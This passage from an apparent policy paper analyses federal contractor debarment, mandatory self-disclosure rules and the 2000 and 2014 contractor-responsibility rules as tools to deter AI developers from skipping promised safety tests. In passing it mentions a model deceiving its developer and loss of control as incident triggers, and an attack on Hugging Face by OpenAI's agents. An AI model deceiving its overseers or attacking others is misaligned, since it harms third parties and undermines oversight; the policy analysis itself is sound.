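Some indirect evidence suggests that contractors take the threat of exclusion seriously. Robbins and Nguyen, who have both worked as debarring officials, write that companies regularly tell debarring offices about improvements to their ethics programs to avoid exclusion, but that the threat is only one of several reasons for the improvements. Both now work at law firms, which have an interest in clients taking the threat seriously. Also, if a company reforms after an official starts asking questions,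 the threat had not deterred its original misconduct.

Nobody can say with much confidence that exclusion deters ordinary contractors. There is no direct evidence on whether it deters AI developers, because no agency is known to have suspended or debarred one over a safety lapse.

### What exclusion would cost a frontier developer

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. Its 2025 agreement with the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million, an amount the company took in about every 26 hours that quarter. This comparison overstates the agreement's importance, because the department could spend less than the ceiling. Losing sales to other agencies would add to the loss.

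Suppose a developer of this size could release a model two weeks early by skipping a promised test, and the model would raise its revenue by 5 percent during those weeks. Two weeks' revenue is about $2.6 billion, so the gain would be about $130 million. If the early release also won lasting customers from a rival, the gain might be about $1 billion.

The loss depends mostly on how private customers react. The losses Anthropic alleged in court would be a poor guide, because the ban Hegseth announced also covered contractors' private dealings with the company, which a debarment does not restrict. The table therefore uses assumed losses and takes annual revenue to be $68 billion, four times third-quarter revenue.

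| What the developer loses | Total loss | Chance of exclusion needed to outweigh a $130 million gain | Chance needed to outweigh a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $200 million ceiling | $0.2 billion | 65% | Cannot outweigh it |
| The ceiling and 1% of a year's revenue | $0.9 billion | 15% | Cannot outweigh it |
| The ceiling and 5% of a year's revenue | $3.6 billion | 3.6% | 28% |
| The ceiling and 10% of a year's revenue | $7.0 billion | 1.9% | 14% |

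Profit would be a better measure than revenue, but it would shrink both the gain and the loss. If the profit margins were similar, the percentages would hardly change.

The chance that a lapse leads to exclusion is unknown, but it depends on four steps. Somebody must discover the lapse and refer it to an official, who must then establish a ground for exclusion and decide to exclude the company instead of signing an agreement with it. If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the overall chance would be one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. The actual chance is probably lower, because agencies rarely exclude large companies.

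At a one-in-sixteen chance, exclusion would have to cost the developer more than $2.1 billion, about 3 percent of a year's revenue, to outweigh the smaller gain. A loss of that size is plausible if a few large customers left. To outweigh the $1 billion gain, exclusion would have to cost $16 billion, nearly a quarter of a year's revenue. Exclusion might therefore discourage a developer from cutting a corner to save two weeks, but probably not when it believes its market position is at stake.

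Exclusion still compares well with SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which would fall far short of a $130 million gain even if the developer were certain to pay it.

The numbers are very different for a small company. A start-up with $40 million in annual revenue, half of it from federal agencies, would lose $60 million in federal sales during a three-year debarment. Releasing a model two weeks early, on the same assumptions as before, would earn it only about $77,000. A chance of exclusion of about one in 800 would cancel out that gain, unless being first to market was worth much more to the start-up than two weeks of slightly higher sales. Exclusion is therefore likely to be a much stronger deterrent for small suppliers that depend on the government than for the frontier developers whose models carry the greatest risks.

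The government has little influence over how private customers react, and it is not allowed to increase the loss as a punishment. It has more influence over the chance that a lapse is discovered. If discovery were certain and the other three steps each still had an even chance of happening, the overall chance of exclusion would double to one in eight, and the loss needed to outweigh the $130 million gain would fall to about $1 billion.

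## Requiring contractors to report their own lapses

Exclusion can deter a developer only if somebody finds out about the lapse. Since December 2008, federal contractors have had to report certain crimes and false claims of their own, and an official can debar a company whose managers knowingly fail to report them. The agencies that wrote this rule were thinking of fraud, so it doesn't cover most safety lapses. But they had to deal with many of the problems an AI reporting duty would raise.

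### How the 2008 rule works

The Defense Department had earlier invited contractors to disclose fraud voluntarily. GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996) found that 48 of the 100 largest military contractors had done so, but disclosures were few and 63 percent of cases recovered less than $100,000. Cases took an average of 2.8 years to close. In May 2007 the Justice Department asked for a mandatory rule because few companies were disclosing voluntarily. Contractors replied that there might be less fraud to report, or that they were settling problems directly with contracting officers. They offered no specific evidence of these informal disclosures, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008).

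The first draft of the rule exempted commercial items and work done overseas. After a public outcry, Congress ended both exemptions in June 2008 with the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, which covers contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days. The dollar threshold has since risen with inflation.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (clause 52.203-13, 2021) requires a contractor to report in writing when it has "credible evidence" that a manager, employee, agent or subcontractor has broken certain laws in connection with the contract. These laws are the False Claims Act and the federal criminal laws on fraud, bribery, gratuities and conflicts of interest. The report goes to the agency's inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer. If the violation concerns an order under a GSA schedule, the contractor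 must notify the inspectors general of both GSA and the agency that placed the order.

The draft required a company to report whenever it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had committed a crime. Contractors complained that this might cover mere suspicion. The agencies chose "credible evidence" because it gives a company time to check an allegation before reporting it. The report must be "timely". Commenters proposed limits of 30, 60 or 90 days, but the agencies thought a fixed limit would be arbitrary and would cause disputes about when the period began.

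Sellers of commercial products and services must report violations and have a written ethics code, but the clause doesn't require them to have a compliance program with training, periodic audits and a confidential hotline, as it does for other large contractors. Frontier developers mostly sell commercial services, so these lighter requirements would usually apply to them.

The rule already covers some safety lapses. Suppose Marlow, the imaginary developer, told an agency that it had run its biological weapons test, the agency bought the model partly because of that statement, and a Marlow manager later found that the test had not been run. Marlow might well have credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation, which it would have to report. It would have nothing to report if it had promised the test only on its website.

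### Debarment for staying silent

An official can suspend or debar a company if one of its principals knowingly fails to make a timely disclosure, including of significant overpayments. This ground applies until three years after the final payment on the contract, whether or not the contract contains clause 52.203-13, so a developer that sold its model to an agency for $1 could still be debarred for hiding fraud in the sale.

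A principal is an owner, director, officer or senior manager. The agencies wanted officials to read the term broadly and said in the Federal Register that it could include a compliance officer. At an AI company, it would probably include the head of safety testing but not an engineer who noticed a gap in the results. One commenter wanted the ground to cover what principals should have known as well as what they knew. The agencies refused, so a company has some protection if its managers avoid asking questions.

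The agencies admitted that a contractor's failure to report would matter only if the government found the violation itself. They also thought officials were unlikely to exclude a company unless a violation had occurred. Even so, Crawford, Orozco and Zhou (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of Disclosure Considerations for Government Contractors*, call the risk of exclusion the key consideration for contractors deciding whether to report. Their view is some evidence that the threat influences behavior, though they advise contractors for a living.

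### What contractors have reported

Defense contractors made 56 disclosures in about the first eight months, a rate of roughly 84 a year. An official told Government Executive that most involved a single employee, such as one who surfed the internet for several hours a day. Fewer than ten went to investigators, and most of the others ended in a billing adjustment (*Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG’s office*, 2009).

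Reporting then increased. A government contracting blog's *Contractor Disclosure Program* (2014) cites 86 disclosures in six months and 687 cases still open, 80 percent of them about mischarged labor. The Defense Department's inspector general counted 207 disclosures between October 2020 and March 2021, a rate of about 414 a year. Potential recoveries from those 207 totaled $17.4 million, an average of $84,000 per disclosure.

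GSA's contractors report less often, but their cases are larger. GSA OIG's *Inspector General Oversight of U.S. General Services Administration Contracts* counts more than 150 disclosures from 2008 to 2017, about 17 a year, and more than $170 million in recoveries. Many of the disclosures concerned prices, and a pricing error can affect every order under a schedule contract. GSA's inspector general assigns a lawyer, an auditor and an investigator to each case. If they find that the company owes money, the contracting officer can demand payment.

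Recent results from contractor disclosures at the Defense Department are harder to find. DoD OIG (2023) reported $44.5 million recovered in fiscal 2022, but that figure combines disclosures with hotline tips. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) has no separate section on contractor disclosures.

Defense contractors returned more than $200 million in the rule's first decade, according to Capaccio, in *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. That is very little for a department that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on contracts. The rule has clearly produced more reports than the voluntary program did, but many concern employees who cheated their employer as well as the government, and a company has little reason to hide those cases. There is much less evidence that the rule gets companies to report misconduct that senior managers approved,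 and senior managers would usually have approved a decision to release a model without a promised test.

### Criticisms of the rule

Of the 36 commenters who addressed mandatory disclosure in the first draft, 17 wanted it to stay voluntary. Many predicted that companies would report trivial matters to protect themselves. The agencies did not expect many such reports, but the reports about internet surfing suggest that the critics were partly right. Crawford and colleagues say contractors now also make "voluntary" disclosures that the facts may not require, to look trustworthy.

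Some commenters worried about self-incrimination. The agencies replied that the Fifth Amendment does not protect corporations, and they added language to the clause preserving individuals' Fifth Amendment rights and companies' attorney-client privilege. This answers the constitutional objection, but employees may still tell their managers less if they expect the company to report them.

The most serious criticism was that a guilty company may do better by staying silent, because the government can punish a crime the company reports but may never find out about one it hides. The agencies pointed out that companies get credit for disclosing, even when disclosure is mandatory. That credit can be large, as when Consolidated Nuclear Security disclosed timecard fraud at a nuclear site and settled for 1.1 times the government's loss. The Justice Department typically asks for at least double. Sierra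 Nevada, a defense company, did less well. After coming forward in 2012, it identified $6 million in possible overpayments, and more than four years later it paid $14.7 million to settle claims that it had knowingly misclassified costs.

Staying silent has also become riskier for contractors, because whistleblowers filed a record 979 False Claims Act suits in fiscal 2024. A contractor that discloses a problem may gain the defense that the problem was not material if the agency keeps paying, so an agency that learned of a missing AI safety test would need to respond to the report.

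### The 2026 rewrite

The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation will probably keep the reporting duty. Wiley, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), describes the June 2026 proposal for Part 3, which governs the clause, as mainly stylistic. The clause may get a new number, because the FAR Council is considering moving all clauses to a new subpart.

The longer-term risk is to the parts that Congress did not require. The 2008 Act covers crimes and overpayments but, as critics pointed out at the time, does not mention the False Claims Act or make failure to report a ground for debarment. Under the June proposal, the Council would periodically ask the public whether clauses without a basis in statute or executive order should expire, though they would stay in force until the Council removed them. An AI reporting clause without a statute behind it would face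 the same reviews. Congress could also cancel it, as it did the 2016 rule on disclosing labor violations.

### How AI incident reporting compares

Besides the two state laws, the European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable AI models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet this duty.

| | 2008 contractor rule | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
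|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of certain crimes or False Claims Act violations on a government contract | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Much the same incidents as in California | A serious incident, such as a death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach |
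| Deadline | "Timely" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Inspector general and contracting officer | California's Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Protection for marked material, as far as the law allows | Exempt from the state's public records law | Similar to California's | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |
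| Penalty for not reporting | Suspension or debarment | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI laws set firmer deadlines than the contractor rule, but they mostly cover harm. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and most of its triggers require injury, death or damage on a very large scale. None of these incident-reporting rules would require Marlow to report a skipped test that had hurt nobody. The contractor rule is closer to what a debarring official needs, because it covers misconduct whether or not anyone was harmed.

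### An outline of an AI disclosure clause

A clause for AI developers could combine the contractor rule's focus on misconduct with the deadlines in the AI laws. It should apply to any contract that supplies a frontier model, whatever the price, since developers have sold access for as little as 47 cents. It should also bind a developer that sells through a cloud company. Agencies would have to write it separately into other transaction agreements.

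**What to report.** A developer would report credible evidence that it had failed to run a test or apply a safeguard required by the contract, a law or its own framework for a model it supplies to the government. It would also report credible evidence that it had misled the government about such a failure. Something similar already exists for hardware, since defense contractors may use the disclosure program to report non-conforming parts, according to DoD OIG's *Contractor Disclosure Program*.

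Credible evidence would include a release record with no results for a required test, or a written finding by the developer's own safety staff that a safeguard was missing. It would not include a rumor or an outside expert's opinion that a completed test was too easy. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework would not have triggered a report by itself, but an internal OpenAI memo agreeing with it probably would have.

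**When to report.** The developer could have up to 15 days to check an allegation, then 72 hours to send a short notice and 30 days to send a full report. The 15-day limit would stop a company from delaying its report by never finishing its inquiry. Contractors may soon be used to the 72-hour deadline, because the June 2026 proposals would apply it to reports under several security rules.

The inspectors general who receive these reports know how to investigate false invoices, but few have staff who can assess a developer's failure to test its model for biological weapons risks. GSA could replace the auditor on its three-person teams with a technical specialist from a body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

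The current clause lets an agency share a contractor's documents with any executive agency that has jurisdiction. That is too broad for a report that explains how to get weapons instructions out of a model. The developer should file a short notice that identifies the model and the missed commitment and describes the progress of the repair, and put the technical details in a separate annex that only named officials can open. A contract clause cannot override the Freedom of Information Act, so guaranteeing secrecy would require a statute.

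**Protection for honest reporters.** Timely disclosure is only one factor in a debarment decision. The new clause could presume that a company is presently responsible if it reported on time, told the whole truth and fixed the problem. The presumption should not protect a developer whose senior managers knew about the lapse before the release. Otherwise a company could skip a test, release early to earn the $130 million in the previous section's example, and then report itself. The agency should still be able to stop using the model until the developer has run the test.

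This protection would not bind California's attorney general or stop the Defense Secretary from using a report in a supply chain risk order. A developer that had fallen out with the administration, as Anthropic did, might reasonably hesitate to report its own failures. A contract clause could not restrict such uses of reports, but Congress could do so by statute.

The FAR Council could add hiding a safety lapse to the existing ground for debarment. Until then, an agency could put the reporting clause in its own contracts, so that a deliberate failure to report would be a breach that might justify debarment. Agencies already pursue similar failures in cybersecurity. The Defense Department's inspector general was investigating companies that had failed to report cyber incidents, according to Morgan Lewis' *False Claims Act Defense-Related Enforcement in FY 2023 and on the Horizon* (2024).

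The penalty will work only if failures to report are likely to be discovered. Since the 2008 rule seems to work best when the wrongdoer is a junior employee, the AI clause should restore the requirement for a confidential hotline, from which commercial sellers are now exempt, and let employees report concerns directly to the inspector general. SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, so the extra cost would be small.

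## The 2000 contractor responsibility rule and its revocation in 2001

An AI safety rule for contracting officers would have a close precedent. In December 2000 the Clinton administration amended the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to define a company's "integrity and business ethics" as including a satisfactory record of obeying the law. The rule was in force for 74 days before the Bush administration suspended it, and the FAR Council revoked it at the end of 2001.

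### Why the Clinton administration wanted a rule

Congress put the integrity standard into statute in 1984, and for years the regulation just repeated the statute's wording. In February 1997 Vice President Al Gore told leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, that the administration would have contracting officers consider whether companies obeyed labor law. He said companies that wanted federal business had "better maintain a safe workplace and respect civil, human, and union rights".

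The Congressional Research Service's *The Contractor Responsibility Regulation* describes the evidence behind this promise. GAO had found that 80 firms that violated the National Labor Relations Act received more than $23 billion in federal contracts in fiscal 1993, about 13 percent of the total. GAO then compared a list of contractors with 1994 workplace safety inspections. Inspectors had cited 261 of them for violations, and those companies held $38 billion in contracts. Thirty-five people had died at the worksites of 50 contractors.

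These figures show that the government bought a lot from companies that broke the law, but not that those companies did worse work for the government. A House committee hearing in October 1999 established that the proposal was not based on any study or empirical data.

### Two drafts and a final rule

The first proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (1999), appeared in the Federal Register in July 1999. Contracting officers would normally wait for a final ruling before holding a violation against a bidder, but they could sometimes act on "persuasive evidence" alone. Bidders would also need good "workplace practices" on matters such as training and keeping workers. The government received more than 1,500 letters about the proposal, most of them critical.

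The FAR Council published a revised proposal in the Federal Register in June 2000. It dropped the clause on workplace practices, told officers to consult agency lawyers before rejecting a bidder on integrity grounds, and added a certification in which bidders would disclose their violations. The council received only about 300 comments, many of them copies of one form letter. GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency both submitted comments opposing the change, even though GSA's administrator sits on the council and was helping to write the rule. In July the House voted 228 to 190 for an amendment denying funds for the proposal, but the amendment did not survive the final budget negotiations.

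The council could have issued the final rule at the end of August, but it waited until December 20, after the presidential election. The rule took effect on January 19, 2001, President Clinton's last full day in office.

| Version | The integrity standard | Guidance on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics" | None specific to integrity |
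| First proposal, July 1999 | The same words, with examples of a bad record: "persuasive evidence" of breaking tax laws, or "substantial noncompliance" with labor, employment, environmental, antitrust or consumer protection laws | Normally a final ruling, but persuasive evidence of a pattern could be enough |
| Revised proposal, June 2000 | Adds "including satisfactory compliance with federal laws" and names the same kinds of law | Officers "may consider all relevant credible information", giving most weight to decisions from the past three years |
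| Final rule, in force January 19 to April 3, 2001 | Adds "including satisfactory compliance with the law" and names the same kinds of law | Officers "must consider all relevant credible information", with a ranking of convictions, judgments and other findings |
| After the stay and revocation | "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics" | None specific to integrity |

### What the rule asked of contracting officers

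The final rule, in the Federal Register of December 20, 2000, listed the evidence in descending order of importance:

1. Convictions and civil judgments for fraud or crime in public contracting, antitrust violations in bidding, and offenses such as theft, bribery, tax evasion and making false statements.
2. Indictments for the same offenses.
3. Findings under tax, labor and employment, environmental, antitrust or consumer protection law. These were felony convictions and indictments, federal court judgments in civil cases that the United States had brought, and adverse decisions by federal administrative law judges, boards or commissions.

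One violation would not normally disqualify a bidder, but "repeated, pervasive, or significant" violations might. If a company had signed an administrative agreement and corrected the problem, the officer was supposed to take that into account. An officer who rejected a bidder had to tell it why.

The rule did not specify how many violations counted as repeated, or how an officer should compare unpaid overtime with a chemical spill. The officer's duty also extended beyond the list, because "all relevant credible information" could include violations of state and even foreign law.

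California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much the rule would have left to the contracting officer's discretion. If the rule were in force today, a judgment that OpenAI had made false statements would probably belong in the top group. A judgment for unfair competition or nuisance alone would not be on the list, since the third group covered civil judgments only in cases brought by the United States. The officer would still have to consider it, but with no guidance on how much weight to give it. The rule would have offered even less guidance on a broken voluntary promise, which violates no law.

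For contracts above $100,000, bidders also had to complete a new certification. They ticked a box to say whether, in the past three years, they had a felony conviction under any of the five kinds of law, had lost a civil case to the United States, or had received an agency decision finding a willful violation. They had to disclose pending felony indictments too. A false answer could be a crime. Officers could then ask for details. The council expected 50,000 bidders to spend an extra 505,000 hours a year on the certification, including recordkeeping.

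### The arguments for and against

Supporters thought public money should not reward lawbreakers. Carl Pope, who ran the Sierra Club, called it "simply irresponsible" to let chronic lawbreakers receive tax dollars, as quoted in EHS Today's *Sierra Club, AFL-CIO Blast Bush* (2001). The AFL-CIO described the rule as a way to prevent debarments, because contracting officers would notice a bad record before awarding a contract. It expected little extra paperwork, since companies already collected similar information for insurers and financial regulators. At least one contractors' group, the Sheet Metal and Air Conditioning Contractors National Association, also publicly opposed suspending the rule, according to Government Executive's *Democrats, labor groups condemn move to reverse contractor ethics rule* (2001).

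Most business groups called it the "blacklisting" rule. Two days after the council published it, the Business Roundtable, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other associations sued in federal court in Washington. Their lawyers, Wiley, Rein & Fielding (2000), attacked the rule as arbitrary and a "midnight" regulation. The associations also argued that the council had understated the rule's cost and so avoided a proper cost-benefit analysis. The Chamber counted more than 300 statutes that an officer might have to consider. Associated Builders and Contractors, another plaintiff, feared that unions, competitors and disgruntled employees would use false accusations to make companies lose contracts, according to ISHN's *Business community pleased with repeal of blacklisting reg*.

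The complaint that officers would judge unproved allegations was a fair criticism of the 1999 draft but a weaker one of the final rule, which gave most weight to court and agency rulings. The final rule still counted indictments and decisions under appeal, however, and officers had to consider credible accusations from unions.

The objection about expertise was stronger. GSA warned that officers would have no "feel" for how serious many of the offenses were. A lawyer could help only if they knew the relevant field, and agency procurement lawyers seldom specialize in pollution or consumer protection. The council replied that the statute already required officers to judge integrity, so guidance could only help them. But the council overlooked the certification, through which officers would have learned of many violations they had never had to consider.

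Officers rarely used the power, and both sides could cite this in their favor. From fiscal year 1996 through 1999, agencies sent the Small Business Administration only 20 findings that a small company lacked integrity, and it refused to overrule the officer in 10 of them. The council took this as evidence that few small companies had anything to fear, but one would also expect few findings if officers rarely checked companies' integrity.

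### Suspension by deviation

On January 31, 2001, twelve days after the rule took effect, the Civilian Agency Acquisition Council told agencies that they could suspend it until July 19 through a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from the regulation for a whole group of contracts. The council's chairman, Al Matera, was a GSA official who had submitted GSA's objections in August 2000 and signed the final rule that December. He later signed the government-wide stay in March 2001.

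GSA and the Interior Department suspended the rule first, and other agencies followed over the next few weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended it on March 15 through Hagan's *Class Deviation from Federal Acquisition Circular 97-21* (2001). The Defense Department, the largest buyer, issued no deviation, and the State Department intended to keep applying the rule, according to Government Executive's *Acquisition council delays contractor ethics rules* (2001). So for about two months, a bidder's obligations depended on which agency it wanted to sell to.

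The suspension was legally doubtful. Class deviations are meant to meet an agency's particular needs. The statute the agencies cited allows them to postpone a rule's effective date, but this rule's effective date had already passed. In a memorandum for Senator Joseph Lieberman, the Congressional Research Service concluded that a court could well find the suspension deficient.

On April 3, the FAR Council stayed the rule across the government for up to 270 days, restored the old text, and proposed revoking the rule permanently (Federal Register, 2001). It said that 30 days had not been enough time to train officers or for companies to set up systems to track their violations. It also said that the standard certification assured companies they did not need to build such a system, but that the version for commercial products left this out by mistake.

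Lieberman objected that the council had suspended the rule without first seeking public comment. When the council later asked for comments on the stay, 91 of the 98 it received supported the suspension. The business groups withdrew their lawsuit after the April proposal, so no court decided whether the rule was lawful.

### Why the FAR Council revoked the rule

The council published the revocation in the Federal Register on December 27, 2001, after 4,698 comments and a public meeting with 27 speakers. It agreed that the government should not do business with lawbreakers but called the rule "unworkable and defective". It argued that contracting officers lacked the expertise to apply the rule, that different officers might reach different conclusions about the same company, and that repeated rejections could amount to de facto debarment. The council also thought that the certification imposed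 a burden with little benefit and that companies might stop bidding if they could not predict how officers would judge them.

Its main argument was that debarment already dealt with the problem, through officials who had the staff and procedures for it.

A year earlier, the same council had considered most of these arguments and rejected them. It had said that the ranking of evidence gave officers a more objective framework, but now said the ranking did not solve the problem. It cited the public comments but no new study. The rule had barely operated, so the change of administration explains the reversal better than anything the council had learned since.

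The council was right that debarring officials are better placed than contracting officers to judge a company's whole record. But contracting officers still had to judge companies' records after the rule was revoked, and the council said in April that they could still take violations of the listed laws into account. Any lack of expertise would surely have remained a problem without the rule's guidance.

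In January 2002 the White House budget director ordered a review of federal contracts with Enron, the energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. GSA suspended both companies in March, the day after prosecutors indicted Andersen for destroying documents. The suspensions gave the council some support, since the existing rules had been enough for a notorious case with an indictment. But those rules had not made officers look at the less notorious violators that GAO had found.

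### What an AI safety rule could do differently

The rule took effect nearly four years after Gore's speech and one day before the officials who believed in it left office. The new administration could therefore say that nobody had come to rely on it. A hostile administration could still repeal an AI rule that had operated for two or three years, but the rule would be harder to dismiss, because developers would already have paid for compliance and supporters could point to actual decisions instead of predictions.

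The 2000 rule's breadth also earned it an unusual range of opponents. Universities opposed it because they sometimes break employment rules, and so did the Food Marketing Institute (2000), which represents grocers. A rule limited to frontier models would affect a handful of rich companies that would lobby hard but could not easily recruit grocers and universities as allies. Limiting the rule to models that agencies buy would also help answer critics who saw no connection between a company's legal record and its fitness for a contract.

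A rule for AI developers would have to give contracting officers a much simpler task than the 2000 rule did. A ranking of findings like the one in that rule would be of little use, because courts and agencies have made hardly any findings about AI safety lapses. Asking whether a developer's safety record is "satisfactory" would repeat the mistake of having officers judge matters outside their expertise, and they understand AI safety even less than tax law. They could instead check whether the developer had supplied results for each test its framework required for the model it was offering. If a result was missing or disputed, a technical body could examine it, and any suspicion of dishonesty would go to the debarring official.

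A well-drafted rule would still be easy to undo. Class deviations let agencies drop the 2000 rule within weeks, and agencies have used them again to adopt the current rewrite of the FAR, so they could presumably suspend an AI rule in the same way. In March 2002, Representative Albert Wynn introduced a bill to write the Clinton rule into statute, where the council could not repeal it, but neither committee that received the bill acted on it. A later administration did remain free to issue a similar rule, because the council had used ordinary rulemaking for the repeal and Congress had not canceled the rule under the Congressional Review Act.

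## The Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order, 2014 to 2017

Nearly thirteen years after the FAR Council revoked the Clinton rule, President Obama tried a narrower version. His Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order covered only labor law and gave contracting officers expert advisors. It failed more completely than the Clinton rule had. A judge blocked most of it the day before it was due to take effect, and Congress then canceled the implementing rule in a way that stops agencies from simply reissuing it.

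### The evidence behind the order

Obama administration officials argued that the government was still buying from companies with bad labor records. GAO had examined the 50 largest wage violations and the 50 largest workplace safety penalties of fiscal years 2005 to 2009. Companies that later won new federal contracts accounted for almost two-thirds of the wage violations and almost 40 percent of the safety penalties, according to DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* (2016), the final rule.

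In 2013 the majority staff of the Senate labor committee counted 1,776 violations by 49 contractors between 2007 and 2012. Those companies paid $196 million in penalties and back wages, according to the Department of Labor's *Guidance for Executive Order 13673* (2016). In 2012 they won $81 billion in contracts, about 16 percent of federal contract spending. A raw count of violations makes large employers look bad, because a company with 100,000 workers has more chances to break the law than one with 100. The count is less useful than the staff's explanation of why officers ignored the violations, which was that they seldom looked beyond the databases they had to check and had no guidance on when violations added up to a poor record of integrity.

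The Clinton administration had not been able to show that lawbreakers did worse work for the government. Obama's officials cited three studies as evidence that they did. In 1985 the housing department's inspector general found a direct relationship between labor violations and construction defects on the department's projects. A 2003 study of 30 randomly chosen New York City builders found that those with labor violations were more than five times as likely to get a low performance rating. In 2013 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found that a quarter of 28 contractors with the worst violations had significant performance problems.

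The New York comparison is probably the best of these, but it covers only 30 builders in one city. The think tank's figure means little unless one knows how often contractors with clean records also had problems. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI developers.

### How the rule would have worked

Obama signed the order on July 31, 2014. The FAR Council and the Labor Department published the final rule and guidance on August 25, 2016, after the council had received about 12,600 responses to its proposal. For a bidder, the process would have gone like this:

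1. A company bidding for a contract above $500,000 said whether an agency, arbitrator or court had found against it in the past three years under any of 14 federal labor laws and executive orders.
2. If the answer was yes and the contracting officer had begun a responsibility determination, the company disclosed four facts about each finding: the law, the case number, the date and the body that made it. These became public. The company could also submit evidence that it had fixed the problem, which stayed private unless the company chose otherwise.
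3. The agency's labor compliance advisor, a new senior post, obtained the decisions, rated how bad the violations were and sent the officer written advice, normally within three business days.
4. The officer decided whether the company had a satisfactory record of integrity and recorded how the advice had affected the decision. A single violation would not usually be enough to reject a bidder.
5. If the company had not adequately repaired severe violations, the advisor could recommend a labor compliance agreement, in which it promised an enforcement agency to put things right. It could usually win the contract first and negotiate the agreement afterward.
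6. The winner updated its disclosures every six months. In response to new violations, the officer could decline to extend the contract, terminate it or refer the company to the debarring official.

*Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* (Federal Register, 2014) lists the 14 laws, which included the main statutes on wages, workplace safety, union rights, discrimination and family leave. The order also covered equivalent state laws, but the FAR Council postponed nearly all of that part. Subcontractors with work worth more than $500,000 also had to disclose their violations, unless they sold off-the-shelf items. The council first proposed that subcontractors report to the main contractor, but it had them report to the Labor Department after contractors objected that they could not judge another company's labor record.

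Advisors were to rate violations using four terms. The definitions below come from the order and the rule, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Rating | What it meant for labor violations | A similar lapse by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Many workers affected, a high degree of risk or harm, or large damages or fines | Releasing a model to a whole department without the promised safeguards |
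| Repeated | Another violation of the same or a very similar requirement within three years | Skipping the same promised test for two models in a row |
| Willful | The company knew its conduct was illegal, or recklessly ignored whether it was | Managers approve a release knowing that the test is missing |
| Pervasive | A pattern of violations showing basic disregard for the law | Missing tests across several models and kinds of risk |

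This scale is more helpful than the Clinton rule's undefined terms, "repeated, pervasive, or significant". An AI rule could use this scale with few changes.

The requirement to disclose findings that companies were still contesting caused the most trouble. Companies had to report workplace safety citations before any judge had reviewed them. The same applied to complaints from the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces union rights, and to letters from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission saying it had reasonable cause to believe an employer had discriminated. Supporters could reply that appeals take years and that a company with a bad record would otherwise keep winning contracts in the meantime.

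Two other parts of the order did not concern responsibility. Contractors had to give workers a statement of their hours and pay. On contracts above $1 million, except those for commercial items, they could not require employees to agree in advance to arbitrate claims about sexual assault or civil rights violations.

### What it would have cost

The agencies estimated that the rule would cost $474 million in its first year and $424 million in its second. Companies would pay $458 million of the first-year cost and the government the rest. The agencies said they lacked the data to quantify the benefits.

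Companies would have spent little of this money on disclosing violations. Systems to track violations ($291 million) and time spent reading and understanding the rule ($127 million) made up 91 percent of their first-year cost. The agencies estimated that fewer than 10 percent of contractors had anything to disclose, so companies would have spent most of the money confirming that they had nothing to report.

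An AI rule could avoid most of this expense. The Obama rule affected about 24,000 contractors and subcontractors, at an average first-year cost of around $19,000 each. If a dozen frontier developers each spent $1 million on compliance, the total would be $12 million. The developers should also already know which tests they have run.

### The injunction

Associated Builders and Contractors, which had also sued over the Clinton rule, challenged this one in Texas, joined by one of its local chapters and an association of security companies. The defendants included Anne Rung, who ran the White House's procurement policy office. On October 24, 2016, Judge Marcia Crone blocked the disclosure and arbitration requirements nationwide. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016), she found that the plaintiffs would probably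 win, but this was not a final judgment.

Crone first held that the president and the agencies had probably exceeded their authority. Congress had specified in detail how agencies and courts should enforce the labor laws, and most of those laws did not provide for disqualifying contractors. Those that did, such as the Davis-Bacon Act, allowed it only after a full hearing and a final decision. She relied on *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal union law. A federal appeals court had later applied similar reasoning to a president's order.

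Crone also wrote that for decades neither Congress nor the FAR Council had thought contracting officers should consider alleged labor violations when judging a contractor's responsibility. She overlooked the short-lived 2000 rule, though that rule relied mostly on rulings rather than allegations.

The argument about authority would be weaker against an AI rule, because no federal AI safety statute sets out its own penalties. A developer could not rely on a state law such as California's SB 53, because state law cannot limit how the federal government buys. The government would still have to show that the rule served economy and efficiency in purchasing, the purpose of the statute that presidents use for such orders.

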